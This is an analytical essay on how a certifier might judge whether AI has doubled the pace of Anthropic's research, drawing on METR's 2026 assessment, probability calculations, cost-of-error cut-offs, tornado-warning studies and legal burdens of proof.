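METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, tried to measure the acceleration itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free AI use for the analysis.

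METR's access was limited, although METR described it as "unprecedented". Park (2026), in the Korean-language summary *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, explains that METR had to request each item and could not search Anthropic's data and documents freely. Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

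Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and they were less sure about broader, vaguer work. METR had not expected such a large acceleration. It required more evidence than it would have for a modest speed-up, because diminishing returns and the need for compute should make a large one hard to achieve.

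The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which gives the factor of 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

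The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable analysis choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. This wider range shows that the interval understates METR's overall uncertainty, but it is not itself a confidence interval, because nobody has said how much to trust each choice.

The choice of which developers' models to include matters a great deal, because the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included all of them. METR gives two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and put 1.4 closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that the wider comparison understates Anthropic's progress. The public evidence is not enough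 to tell which explanation is right.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

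In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, since they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores show a similar change about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic was later to get the same one-off benefit from large-scale reasoning training.

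If this is right, the factor could still be close to 2, but automation would not be the cause and there would be less reason to expect further acceleration. This explanation fits METR's view that other factors were at work in late 2025. It isn't direct evidence against METR's judgment about October 2026, because a training method that raised the pace a year earlier may have little to do with what sustains it now. But outside readers can't test that judgment, and the benchmark trend would look much the same under either explanation. Staff growth is another possible cause: the commentator dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

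### Why benchmark trends lag the research behind them

A benchmark score comes at the end of a long process. After a new AI model becomes available inside the company, researchers learn to use it well. They then use it to find a better training method, test the method in small experiments, and build it into a large training run. No one can measure the result until that run ends. For pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, dprkay guesses that improvements take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to the later stages.

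A certifier who looks only at public models waits even longer, because companies use models internally before releasing them. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 should be taken seriously partly because the internal models were METR's most recent evidence, and they suggested a faster pace.

Fitting a line to a whole year of scores adds another delay. Suppose progress ran at 1.5 times the old pace for six months and at 2.3 times for the next six. The average over the year is 1.9, although the pace has already passed 2. Park explains that METR makes a related distinction between AI's effect at a given moment and its accumulated effect since October 2025. METR expects the accumulated effect to be smaller because AI's contribution grew during the year. Dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about 2.

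Because scores lag behind the research that improves them, if scores began rising faster in October 2025, the research responsible was done earlier, when AI tools were weaker. AI is therefore a less likely explanation for the start of the acceleration than for its continuation, a distinction METR also makes.

A certifier can't simply add a correction for the lag, because the recent data might also exaggerate the trend. Dprkay refitted the same scores with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a steadier rise before and after it. The later slope was then only 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster rise began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. A jump from one larger model is real progress, but it may not happen again the next year. Dprkay also says the whole change in slope might be noise that happens to match what people already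 expected.

### From an interval to a probability

METR's interval for the benchmark estimate runs from well below 2 to well above 2. One can turn this interval into a probability by treating the estimate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios because it puts half the old pace and twice the old pace at equal distances from no change.

The bell curve is centred on the natural logarithm of 1.9, which is 0.642. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, whose logarithms are 0.405 and 1.030, so it is 0.624 wide. A 95 percent interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.159. The threshold of 2 has a logarithm of 0.693, which is 0.051, or about a third of a standard deviation, above the centre, and 37 percent of the curve lies beyond it.

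Even on this scale, METR's interval is not quite symmetrical, since 2.8 is farther from 1.9 than 1.5 is. Stretching the upper half of the curve to reach 2.8 raises the probability to 0.40. So the benchmark data give a probability of roughly 0.4 that Anthropic's pace was more than twice its earlier pace. Centring the curve on the middle of the interval, at about 2.05, would give 0.56. The reason to use 1.9 is that METR reported it as the best estimate, but a small change in the centre can move the probability from below one half to above it.

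This calculation assumes that METR's main analysis is sound, that AECI measures the capabilities the threshold is about, and that the person doing the calculation had no strong opinion beforehand. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of uses. Reading it as a 95 percent chance that the true value lies inside this particular interval requires the last assumption, because it amounts to starting with no preference among possible factors.

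Many people did have a preference. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A sceptic might start with a prior curve centred on 1.22, the middle of that range, but broad enough to leave a 5 percent chance of a factor above 2. (The breadth is an assumption for this example, not Greenblatt's.) The sceptic then combines this prior with METR's estimate, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. METR's estimate gets 78 percent of the weight and the prior gets 22 percent. The combined curve centres on 1.72, and the probability of a factor above 2 rises from 0.05 to 0.15, still well below one half.

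The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. The standard deviation is 0.159 unless the row gives another value. The intervals around METR's 1.4 and dprkay's 1.63 may be wider or narrower than that standard deviation implies, so those rows are rough.

| Assumption | Probability of a factor above 2 |
|---|---|
| Centre 1.9, equal width on both sides | 0.37 |
| Centre 1.9, upper half stretched to reach 2.8 | 0.40 |
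| Centre 2.05, the middle of the interval | 0.56 |
| Sceptical prior centred on 1.22 | 0.15 |
| Equally broad prior centred on 2.5 | 0.53 |
| Centre 1.63, with a separate jump for Mythos | 0.10 |
| Centre 1.4, using all developers' models | 0.01 |
| Even chance that 1.9 or 1.4 is the right centre | 0.19 |

The disagreement over 1.4 matters more than the sampling error. A certifier who is sure that 1.4 is right can practically rule out a doubling, while one who thinks 1.4 and 1.9 are equally likely to be right would give it a probability of about 0.2. Collecting more scores of the same kind would narrow both curves without showing which centre to use. It would be more useful to find out whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, perhaps by retesting the old models on new tasks.

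METR's overall judgment implies a probability of 0.5, if "about twice" means that METR thought the true factor was as likely to be above 2 as below it. METR had seen much more than the benchmark data. The more a reader trusts its reading of the redacted evidence, which outsiders can't check, the further they should move from 0.4 towards 0.5.

These are all probabilities of a doubling relative to Anthropic's *past* pace. The company's threshold also requires a doubling relative to the pace it would expect today without AI, so METR's estimate of AI's share of the speedup matters. The index rose 14 points a year faster than before. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, or about 11 points, Anthropic would have gained about 18 points a year without it. The actual gain of 29 points is only 1.6 times that.

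With AI's share of the increase fixed at 80 percent, the index would have to rise by 40 points a year to pass both tests. That is 25 points more than the past pace of 15. AI would account for 20 of those 25 points, so the pace without AI would be 20. A pace of 40 is 2.7 times the past pace, and the curves centred on 1.9 give a probability of only 0.02 to 0.04 of reaching it. If AI caused the whole increase, the two baselines would be the same and the probability would return to about 0.4. METR called its 80 percent a guess, so a certifier shouldn't put much faith in any exact figure between these probabilities. But someone who quotes 0.4 as the probability that Anthropic had already met the doubling condition is assuming that nearly all the acceleration came from AI.

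The wording also lets Anthropic rely on an expected doubling. An interval for the past year can't give the probability of a future doubling, so a certifier would need a forecast of the next models, which METR saw but could not publish.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When several indicators agree, a certifier has weaker evidence than it seems if the same thing could distort several of them at once. Epoch AI, for example, used four measures of capability to study whether AI progress had accelerated, including its own index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. These measures all come from tests of largely the same models, so if developers began training their models harder on the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain, several measures would rise together.

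Suppose four measures each put the factor at 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.159 on the logarithmic scale. If their errors were independent, averaging the four would halve the standard deviation. The 95 percent interval would shrink to about 1.6 to 2.2, and the probability of a factor above 2 would fall to 0.26.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always move together. The variance of an average of *n* equally noisy measures is one measure's variance times (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) / *n*. With four measures and a correlation of 0.8, that multiplier is 0.85. The interval is about 1.4 to 2.5, hardly narrower than for a single measure, and the probability that the factor is above 2 is 0.36. A certifier who treated the measures as independent would be much too sure that the factor was below 2.

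The same mistake can also produce a false declaration. Suppose a certifier starts from the benchmark probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, and then learns that staff merge far more code, report large speed-ups and use far more AI than before. If each fact is twice as likely when the pace has doubled as when it hasn't, multiplying the odds by two for each gives 16 to 3, a probability of 0.84. But all three may follow from the single fact that staff have started using coding agents for most of their work. If so, the code and the self-reports add almost no evidence once the certifier knows about the AI use, and the odds should double only once, to 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57.

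It is safer to take the indicators one at a time and ask how surprising each would be if the threshold had *not* been crossed, given everything already counted. An indicator adds most when its errors would have different causes from those of the others. For example, tests that outsiders write and keep secret aren't affected by how a developer tunes its models to public benchmarks. Direct estimates of algorithmic progress might also avoid some of the problems with benchmark scores. METR saw such estimates at Anthropic, but they are among the evidence that the company redacted.

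## How much confidence to require, given the costs of error

Whether a certifier should declare a threshold crossed at a probability of 0.4 depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a crossing would do far more harm than a false alarm, it can make sense to declare the threshold crossed while believing that AI has probably not crossed it.

### The cut-off probability

Let *p* be the probability that AI has crossed the threshold. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which is how much worse things go if the certifier declares a crossing that has not happened than if it had made no declaration. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, which is how much worse things go if the certifier misses a real crossing than if it had declared it.

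Declaring is a mistake only if AI has not crossed the threshold, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Not declaring is a mistake only if AI has crossed it, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Declaring therefore has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN). Dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

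*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the cut-off probability.

| Cost of a missed crossing | Calculation | Cut-off probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| 3 times a false alarm | 1 / (1 + 3) | 0.25 |
| 9 times a false alarm | 1 / (1 + 9) | 0.1 |

The preponderance standard suits decisions in which both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) calls the assumption of equal harm ad hoc even for lawsuits, and suspects that courts favor 50 percent largely because no other number between 0 and 100 stands out. Kaplow points out that nobody would make medical decisions this way. Doctors may recommend vitamins to people who have only a small chance of benefiting, but they want to be almost certain of a diagnosis before starting an expensive and dangerous cancer treatment.

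If the probability of a crossing is 0.4, declaring has an expected cost of 0.6 × C_FP and not declaring has an expected cost of 0.4 × C_FN. The certifier should therefore declare if a missed crossing is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm (0.6 / 0.4). For the sceptic who arrived at 0.15, it would need to be about 5.7 times as bad, and for someone at 0.02, 49 times. So two people can disagree widely about the evidence and still agree on what to do, if both think a missed crossing is far worse than a false alarm.

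The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Kaplow notes that raising both by the same factor leaves the standard of proof unchanged. Higher stakes therefore justify a higher standard only when they raise the cost of a false positive by a larger factor than the cost of a false negative.

The confidence required also depends on whose losses the certifier counts. Suppose a developer would lose 60 units from a false alarm and 20 from a missed crossing, and everyone else would lose 100 from a missed crossing. A company that counts only its own losses gets a cut-off of 60 / (60 + 20), or 0.75. A public body that counts everyone's gets 60 / (60 + 120), or 0.33. If the evidence put the probability of a crossing at 0.5, the public body would declare one and the company would not, even if both were honest.

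### Whether a factual finding should depend on the stakes

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. People want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner's argument is about science in general, so it would also apply to deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of research, even though that is a question of fact.

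One reply is that scientists can report a probability and let somebody else decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 0.4 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4, which again requires a value judgment. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) disagreed, arguing that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Jeffrey's argument seems stronger, since a person can bet at odds of 2 to 3 without first accepting any claim about what the right odds are. But the dispute makes little difference to a certifier, who has to either declare the threshold crossed or not, and so has to make the kind of value judgment Rudner describes.

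Estimating the probability and setting the cut-off should be kept separate, because otherwise people may count the same caution twice. Suppose an evaluator believes the probability is 0.2 but reports 0.3 to be safe. The certifier's cut-off is 0.25, chosen because a missed crossing would be three times as bad as a false alarm. The certifier will then declare the threshold crossed, even though the evaluator's real estimate is below the cut-off. An outside evaluator such as METR should therefore give its best estimate without leaning either way, and the certifier should say openly how much worse it assumed a missed crossing to be than a false alarm.

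### What a false alarm costs

A false positive makes the developer pay for logging, security and outside reviews earlier than it needed to, and staff lose time to them. If the declaration delays a model, customers wait longer for any benefits it would have brought, and the developer loses ground to competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this last cost is large. In November 2026 he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An unnecessary six-week delay could use up a good part of a lead like that.

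A false declaration may also lead people to take the next one less seriously. Nobody has enough experience with AI thresholds to measure this effect, but forecasters have issued tornado warnings for decades. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. If forecasters judge the odds accurately, their cut-off for issuing a warning can't be higher than a probability of 0.25. They are therefore acting as though a missed tornado is at least three times as bad as an unnecessary warning. Warnings are also expensive. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at an annual cost of $2.7 billion.

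The best-known evidence that false alarms also kill people is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). It compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later raised their threshold for warning without becoming more skilful, which made them more likely to miss tornadoes.

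Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and inferred that people had stopped responding. Studies that asked people directly have had mixed results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. Yet they didn't seem to know that their county had more false alarms. Almost two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. It is hard to see how people could lose trust in warnings because of false alarms they hadn't noticed. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

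Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average respondent lived in a county where nearly nine in ten warnings were false, so the survey is weak evidence about places where warnings are usually right.

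Researchers at the University of Washington tested whether false alarms make people less likely to comply with winter weather warnings. PreventionWeb describes their experiment as the first evidence that they do. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment for its finding that reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance, so the effect was probably small. *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) reports that people responded better when the warning included a probability.

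False alarms probably reduce trust somewhat. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but its effect on the cut-off is easy to calculate for any assumed amount. Suppose a missed crossing does 9 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the cut-off is 0.1. If each false alarm also destroys a tenth of the value of the next correct declaration, that adds 0.9 to the harm of a false alarm and raises the cut-off to 1.9 / (1.9 + 9), or about 0.17. This is a noticeable change, but a certifier who puts the probability of a crossing at 0.4 would still declare it.

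Unlike a tornado warning, a declaration about AI research can't be checked afterwards by simple observation, because nobody will see whether the acceleration factor was 1.9 or 2.1. People will probably judge a declaration by whether anything bad happened next, so a correct declaration followed by good safeguards could look like a false alarm. A certifier could reduce this problem by publishing its probability. For example, an uneventful year would not discredit the statement "We think it 40 percent likely that our AI has crossed the threshold, and that is enough for us to start logging."

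### What a missed crossing costs

If a certifier misses a crossing, the developer goes without the extra safeguards, so theft or sabotage is harder to detect. Faster progress also makes the delay more serious. If the pace has doubled and the certifier takes six months to notice, AI research will have advanced as much in that time as it used to in a year.

A certifier can't protect its reputation simply by keeping quiet, because missing a crossing can damage trust too. Lim and colleagues cite research in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service.

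C_FN includes only the harm from a missed crossing that a declaration would have prevented, minus what the safeguards would have cost. This greatly affects the value of a delay. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay, which applied to one training run while the company's other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect.

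Other kinds of delay have larger effects. Amodei has also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei proposes for legislation would postpone both by months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they show a 14-day wait achieving more than a six-week one, so the length of a delay is a poor guide to its value.

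Anthropic wanted the six-week delay to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, so it would be unfair to value the delay only by the days it adds. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. A six-week delay is worth about 2 or 3 days if the company makes the same fixes it would have made anyway, but much more if it fixes a weakness that thieves would otherwise have exploited. A certifier weighing a delay therefore needs to know what the developer will do with it.

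### Different standards for different duties

Both costs depend on what a declaration triggers, so no single confidence cut-off is right for declaring that AI has crossed the threshold. The next table uses invented figures in arbitrary units. Each row counts only the costs that its duty adds to those of the duties above it.

| Duty | Cost if AI has not crossed | Net harm prevented if AI has crossed | Cut-off probability |
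|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Six-week training delay | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Halt to development | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |

A certifier that puts the probability of a crossing at 0.4 should require logging, but not a delay or a halt. At 0.6, it should also require the delay. Someone who thinks the delay would prevent twice as much harm would use a cut-off of 60 / (60 + 120), or 0.33, and would want the delay at 0.4 as well. They would be disagreeing about what a delay achieves, which is more useful than disagreeing about whether AI has "really" crossed the threshold.

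Suppose instead that one declaration triggers all three duties. The combined cost is 861 for a false positive and 279 for a false negative, so the cut-off is 0.76. A certifier who puts the probability of a crossing at 0.4 would correctly refuse to declare. The developer would then not have to do the extra logging, even though its expected net benefit at that probability is 7 units (0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 1). Attaching a halt to a threshold can make a developer less safe at every probability between 0.05 and 0.76, because it raises the proof needed for the other duties.

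It is better to require less proof for light duties and more for burdensome ones. Anthropic can therefore use a lower standard of proof than OpenAI, because its duties are mostly light, whereas OpenAI has to halt development at its Critical threshold. OpenAI attaches lighter duties to its High threshold, but High requires less capability than Critical, not less certainty. A model with a 40 percent chance of being Critical might need stronger safeguards than those for High, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what they would be.

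The main difficulty with graded standards is that certifiers can't measure probabilities precisely enough to use many steps. A small shift in the centre of METR's curve moved the probability of a doubling past one half. A policy with steps at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 would lead to disputes about which step applied. Three steps as far apart as 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 are more practical. When a cut-off is as low as 0.05, it may be simpler still to require the duty unconditionally.

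### If the feared loss is vast

The formula seems to give absurd results when a missed crossing could be catastrophic. Many people in AI safety think that uncontrolled automation of AI research could lead to human extinction. If a missed crossing is a billion times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off probability for declaring a crossing is about one in a billion. No certifier could honestly claim to be that sure that AI has not crossed the threshold, so it would have to declare a crossing whatever the evidence.

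This argument sets C_FN too high. The certifier should count only the danger that the declaration removes. If extinction counts as a loss of a million units, and a six-week delay reduces its probability by 0.03 percentage points when AI has crossed the threshold, the delay prevents an expected loss of 300 units, which is still large but far less than a million.

An unnecessary delay may also increase the chance of a catastrophe, by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose it raises that chance by 0.01 percentage points, which counts as 100 units of harm, and does another 60 units of harm directly. The cut-off is then 160 / (160 + 300), or 0.35. If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, the cut-off would be 10,060 / (10,060 + 30,000), or 0.25. It would not fall below 0.25 however bad the catastrophe was, because both kinds of error make the catastrophe more likely.

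The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the same objection to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form holds that people should take precautions against an activity that threatens harm even if nobody has proved that it causes the harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that this gives no guidance. Regulating and failing to regulate both create risks, so the principle forbids both. It seems to work only when people ignore some of the risks. Sunstein also thinks that people often react to how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is.

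These arguments are compatible with taking precautions against unlikely disasters. Sunstein accepts that a small chance of harm can justify regulation, and compares the sensible core of the precautionary principle to insurance. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) goes further and defends special precautions against catastrophic risks, partly because people underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe. The cut-off formula gives the same result when a precaution is cheap and has no dangerous side effects. For example, if better logging would reduce the chance of extinction even slightly, a developer should adopt it at almost any probability of a crossing.

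People disagree about whether burdensome duties reduce the danger at all, and more evidence about the acceleration factor will not settle this. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal to slow down. If Amodei is right, C_FN for a halt is negative, meaning a halt would make things worse even if AI had certainly crossed the threshold, so no level of confidence would justify one. If Lifland is right, a modest probability that AI had crossed the threshold would be enough to justify one.

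Loss of trust also stops the cut-off from falling to zero, because people would soon learn nothing from a certifier that declared a crossing every year regardless of the evidence. If each false alarm destroys a tenth of the value of the next correct declaration, the harm from a false alarm grows with the harm from a missed crossing, and the cut-off can't fall below 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09.

### When it pays to wait for more data

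Certifiers can also wait for more evidence, but waiting has value only if it could change the decision. For the six-week delay in the table above, either mistake carries a loss of 60 units and the cut-off is 0.5. At a probability of 0.4, the certifier would not require the delay, and the expected loss from that choice is 0.4 × 60, or 24 units.

Suppose the certifier could commission a study that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not AI has crossed the threshold. The certifier would require the delay after a positive result, which would raise the probability of a crossing from 0.4 to 0.73, but not after a negative result, which would lower it to 0.14. The certifier would be wrong 20 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 12 units, compared with 24 without the study. The study would therefore save 12 units if its result arrived immediately and cost nothing.

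Studies take time, and if AI has already crossed the threshold, some of the harm will happen during the wait. Suppose the wait uses up 20 of the 60 units of harm that the delay could have prevented. The expected loss from waiting and then following the study is 18.4 units, which is still better than 24. But if the wait uses up 40 of the 60 units, a later delay could prevent only 20, and its cut-off rises to 60 / (60 + 20), or 0.75. Even a positive result gives a probability of only 0.73, which is too low to justify the delay, so the certifier should decide without the study.

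The same study cannot change the logging decision, however quickly it is done. The certifier would require logging at any probability above 0.05, and even a negative result would leave the probability at 0.14. So the certifier should require logging now and wait for the study before deciding on the delay.

When evidence keeps arriving, the certifier needs a rule for when to stop collecting it and decide. The statistician Abraham Wald, whom Rudner names among those who had already made a similar argument about accepting hypotheses, devised one during the Second World War. Wald's sequential test compares two hypotheses, for example that the acceleration factor is 2.2 or that it is 1.6. After each new measurement, the certifier calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that measurement would be if the factor were 2.2 than if it were 1.6. The certifier multiplies these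 ratios together and stops when the product is high enough to accept 2.2 or low enough to accept 1.6.

The stopping points depend on the error rates the certifier will accept. If α is the rate of false positives and β the rate of false negatives, the upper limit is about (1 − β) / α and the lower limit about β / (1 − α). With both rates at 10 percent, the certifier declares the threshold crossed when the product passes 9 and finds it not crossed when the product falls below one ninth. The table shows three invented measurements, each as noisy as METR's benchmark estimate.

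| Measured factor | Likelihood ratio | Running product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Keep measuring |
| 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.8 | Keep measuring |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 10.8 | Declare |

If the second and third measurements had been 1.6 and 1.7, the product would have fallen to about 0.05, and the certifier would have stopped and found that the threshold had not been crossed. The certifier sets α and β according to how much harm each kind of error would do. A certifier who thinks false alarms do fairly little harm might accept a 30 percent rate of them while keeping missed crossings at 10 percent. The upper limit then drops to 3, and with the original measurements the certifier declares a crossing after the second one. On average, Wald's test needs fewer measurements than a test with the same error rates that fixes the number in advance, because it stops early when the evidence is clear.

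The test assumes that each measurement's errors are independent, an assumption that fits AI research badly. If Anthropic's older models scored too low on AECI, every later comparison with them will be too high, and the product will pass 9 with more confidence than the evidence justifies. The test also assumes that the true factor stays the same. If AI's contribution is growing, a finding in March that the factor is 1.6 is weak evidence about September, so a certifier would need to start again with each new generation of models. Wald's method is still a useful model for a policy because the developer has to write down, before seeing the data, what result would make it stop waiting.

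Whether to act during the wait depends partly on which mistake can be undone. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes the economic concept of option value, which is the value of precautions that keep choices open while the future is uncertain. A developer can turn off unnecessary logging after a month and lose very little, but it can't recover stolen model weights. A delay is harder to classify because the developer can end it at any time but may never regain the lead it lost.

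### How a standard changes behaviour beforehand

Kaplow's main argument is that a legal standard of proof also changes what people do before anyone judges them, whereas the discussion so far has taken the certifier's situation as given. If courts require less proof, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless ones that might look bad. For example, doctors who fear mistaken malpractice verdicts avoid high-risk patients. When a court punishes past conduct, Kaplow thinks the best standard depends mostly on these two effects and hardly at all on how likely it is that the particular defendant did it.

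Kaplow treats licences, drug approvals and other decisions about future conduct separately, arguing that the regulator should weigh the probability of harm against the costs and benefits of allowing the activity, much as in the cut-off formula. A test for an ordinary driving licence can reasonably demand less certainty that the applicant is safe than a test for driving lorries full of hazardous chemicals. A declaration about AI research is mostly a decision about future conduct, since it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing and concerns the safeguards a developer should have from now on. But developers know about their thresholds in advance, so the other effects Kaplow describes matter too.

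A developer that faces a costly duty at an acceleration factor of 2 might automate its research more cautiously as it approaches that level, which may be what the people who wrote the threshold wanted. It might also limit harmless uses of AI, or useful ones such as automated security research, because they would make it look more automated. In Kaplow's analysis, a higher standard of proof can even increase the number of mistaken findings against people, because more of them feel free to do harmless things that resemble harmful ones. This effect seems unlikely to matter much for a handful of AI companies that each make one or two such decisions a year.

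The more serious problem is that a developer produces most of the evidence about itself. The earlier study, which gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, has a 44 percent chance of a positive result. That result would trigger a delay, and the developer would lose 60 units whether or not AI had crossed the threshold. The developer can therefore expect to lose about 26 units by commissioning the study, even though an immediate result would save society 12. A purely self-interested company would find a reason not to commission it. It might run a small staff survey instead, or drop a measurement that began to suggest the threshold had been crossed.

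Lowering the standard of proof doesn't reliably stop developers from avoiding evidence. Suppose the certifier requires the delay whenever the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 0.3. A developer at 0.4 would face the delay without any study, so it would want one, since a negative result could spare it the delay. But a developer at 0.2 would still have a reason to avoid a study, because a positive result could trigger the delay. Less burdensome duties help more consistently, because a developer has little reason to avoid evidence if the most it would have to do as a result is keep better logs.

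## Burdens of proof and rebuttable presumptions

The side that bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so a developer gains by avoiding a study only if the other side bears the burden. Requiring every developer to prove at all times that it has not crossed a threshold would be harsh, but a rebuttable presumption can shift the burden to a developer once a particular warning sign appears.

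### From a basic fact to a presumed fact

A presumption links a basic fact, which one side has to show, to a presumed fact. In the textbook example, someone proves that they posted a letter, and the court presumes that it arrived. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) explains that most posted letters do arrive and that the sender would otherwise struggle to prove receipt. Lawmakers also create presumptions because one side has better access to the evidence, or for reasons of social policy.

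Lawyers disagree about what happens when the other side responds to a presumption. The nineteenth-century scholar James Bradley Thayer thought that a presumption only obliges the other side to produce some evidence, and that it vanishes once they have produced enough for a reasonable jury to believe them. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test to a woman and her attorney who both swore that they had never received a government notice. Their statements would have been enough to defeat a presumption that it had arrived. Edmund Morgan, a later scholar, thought that a presumption should also shift the burden of persuasion, so that the other side loses unless it disproves the presumed fact.

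The choice between Morgan's view and Thayer's decides close cases. North Dakota presumes that a violent death was an accident rather than suicide. Suppose a man with accident insurance dies of a gunshot wound, and the evidence for accident and suicide is evenly balanced. On Morgan's view, which North Dakota follows, the insurer has to prove suicide and can't, so it pays. On Thayer's view, the insurer's evidence removes the presumption, so the family has to prove an accident. It can't, and gets nothing.

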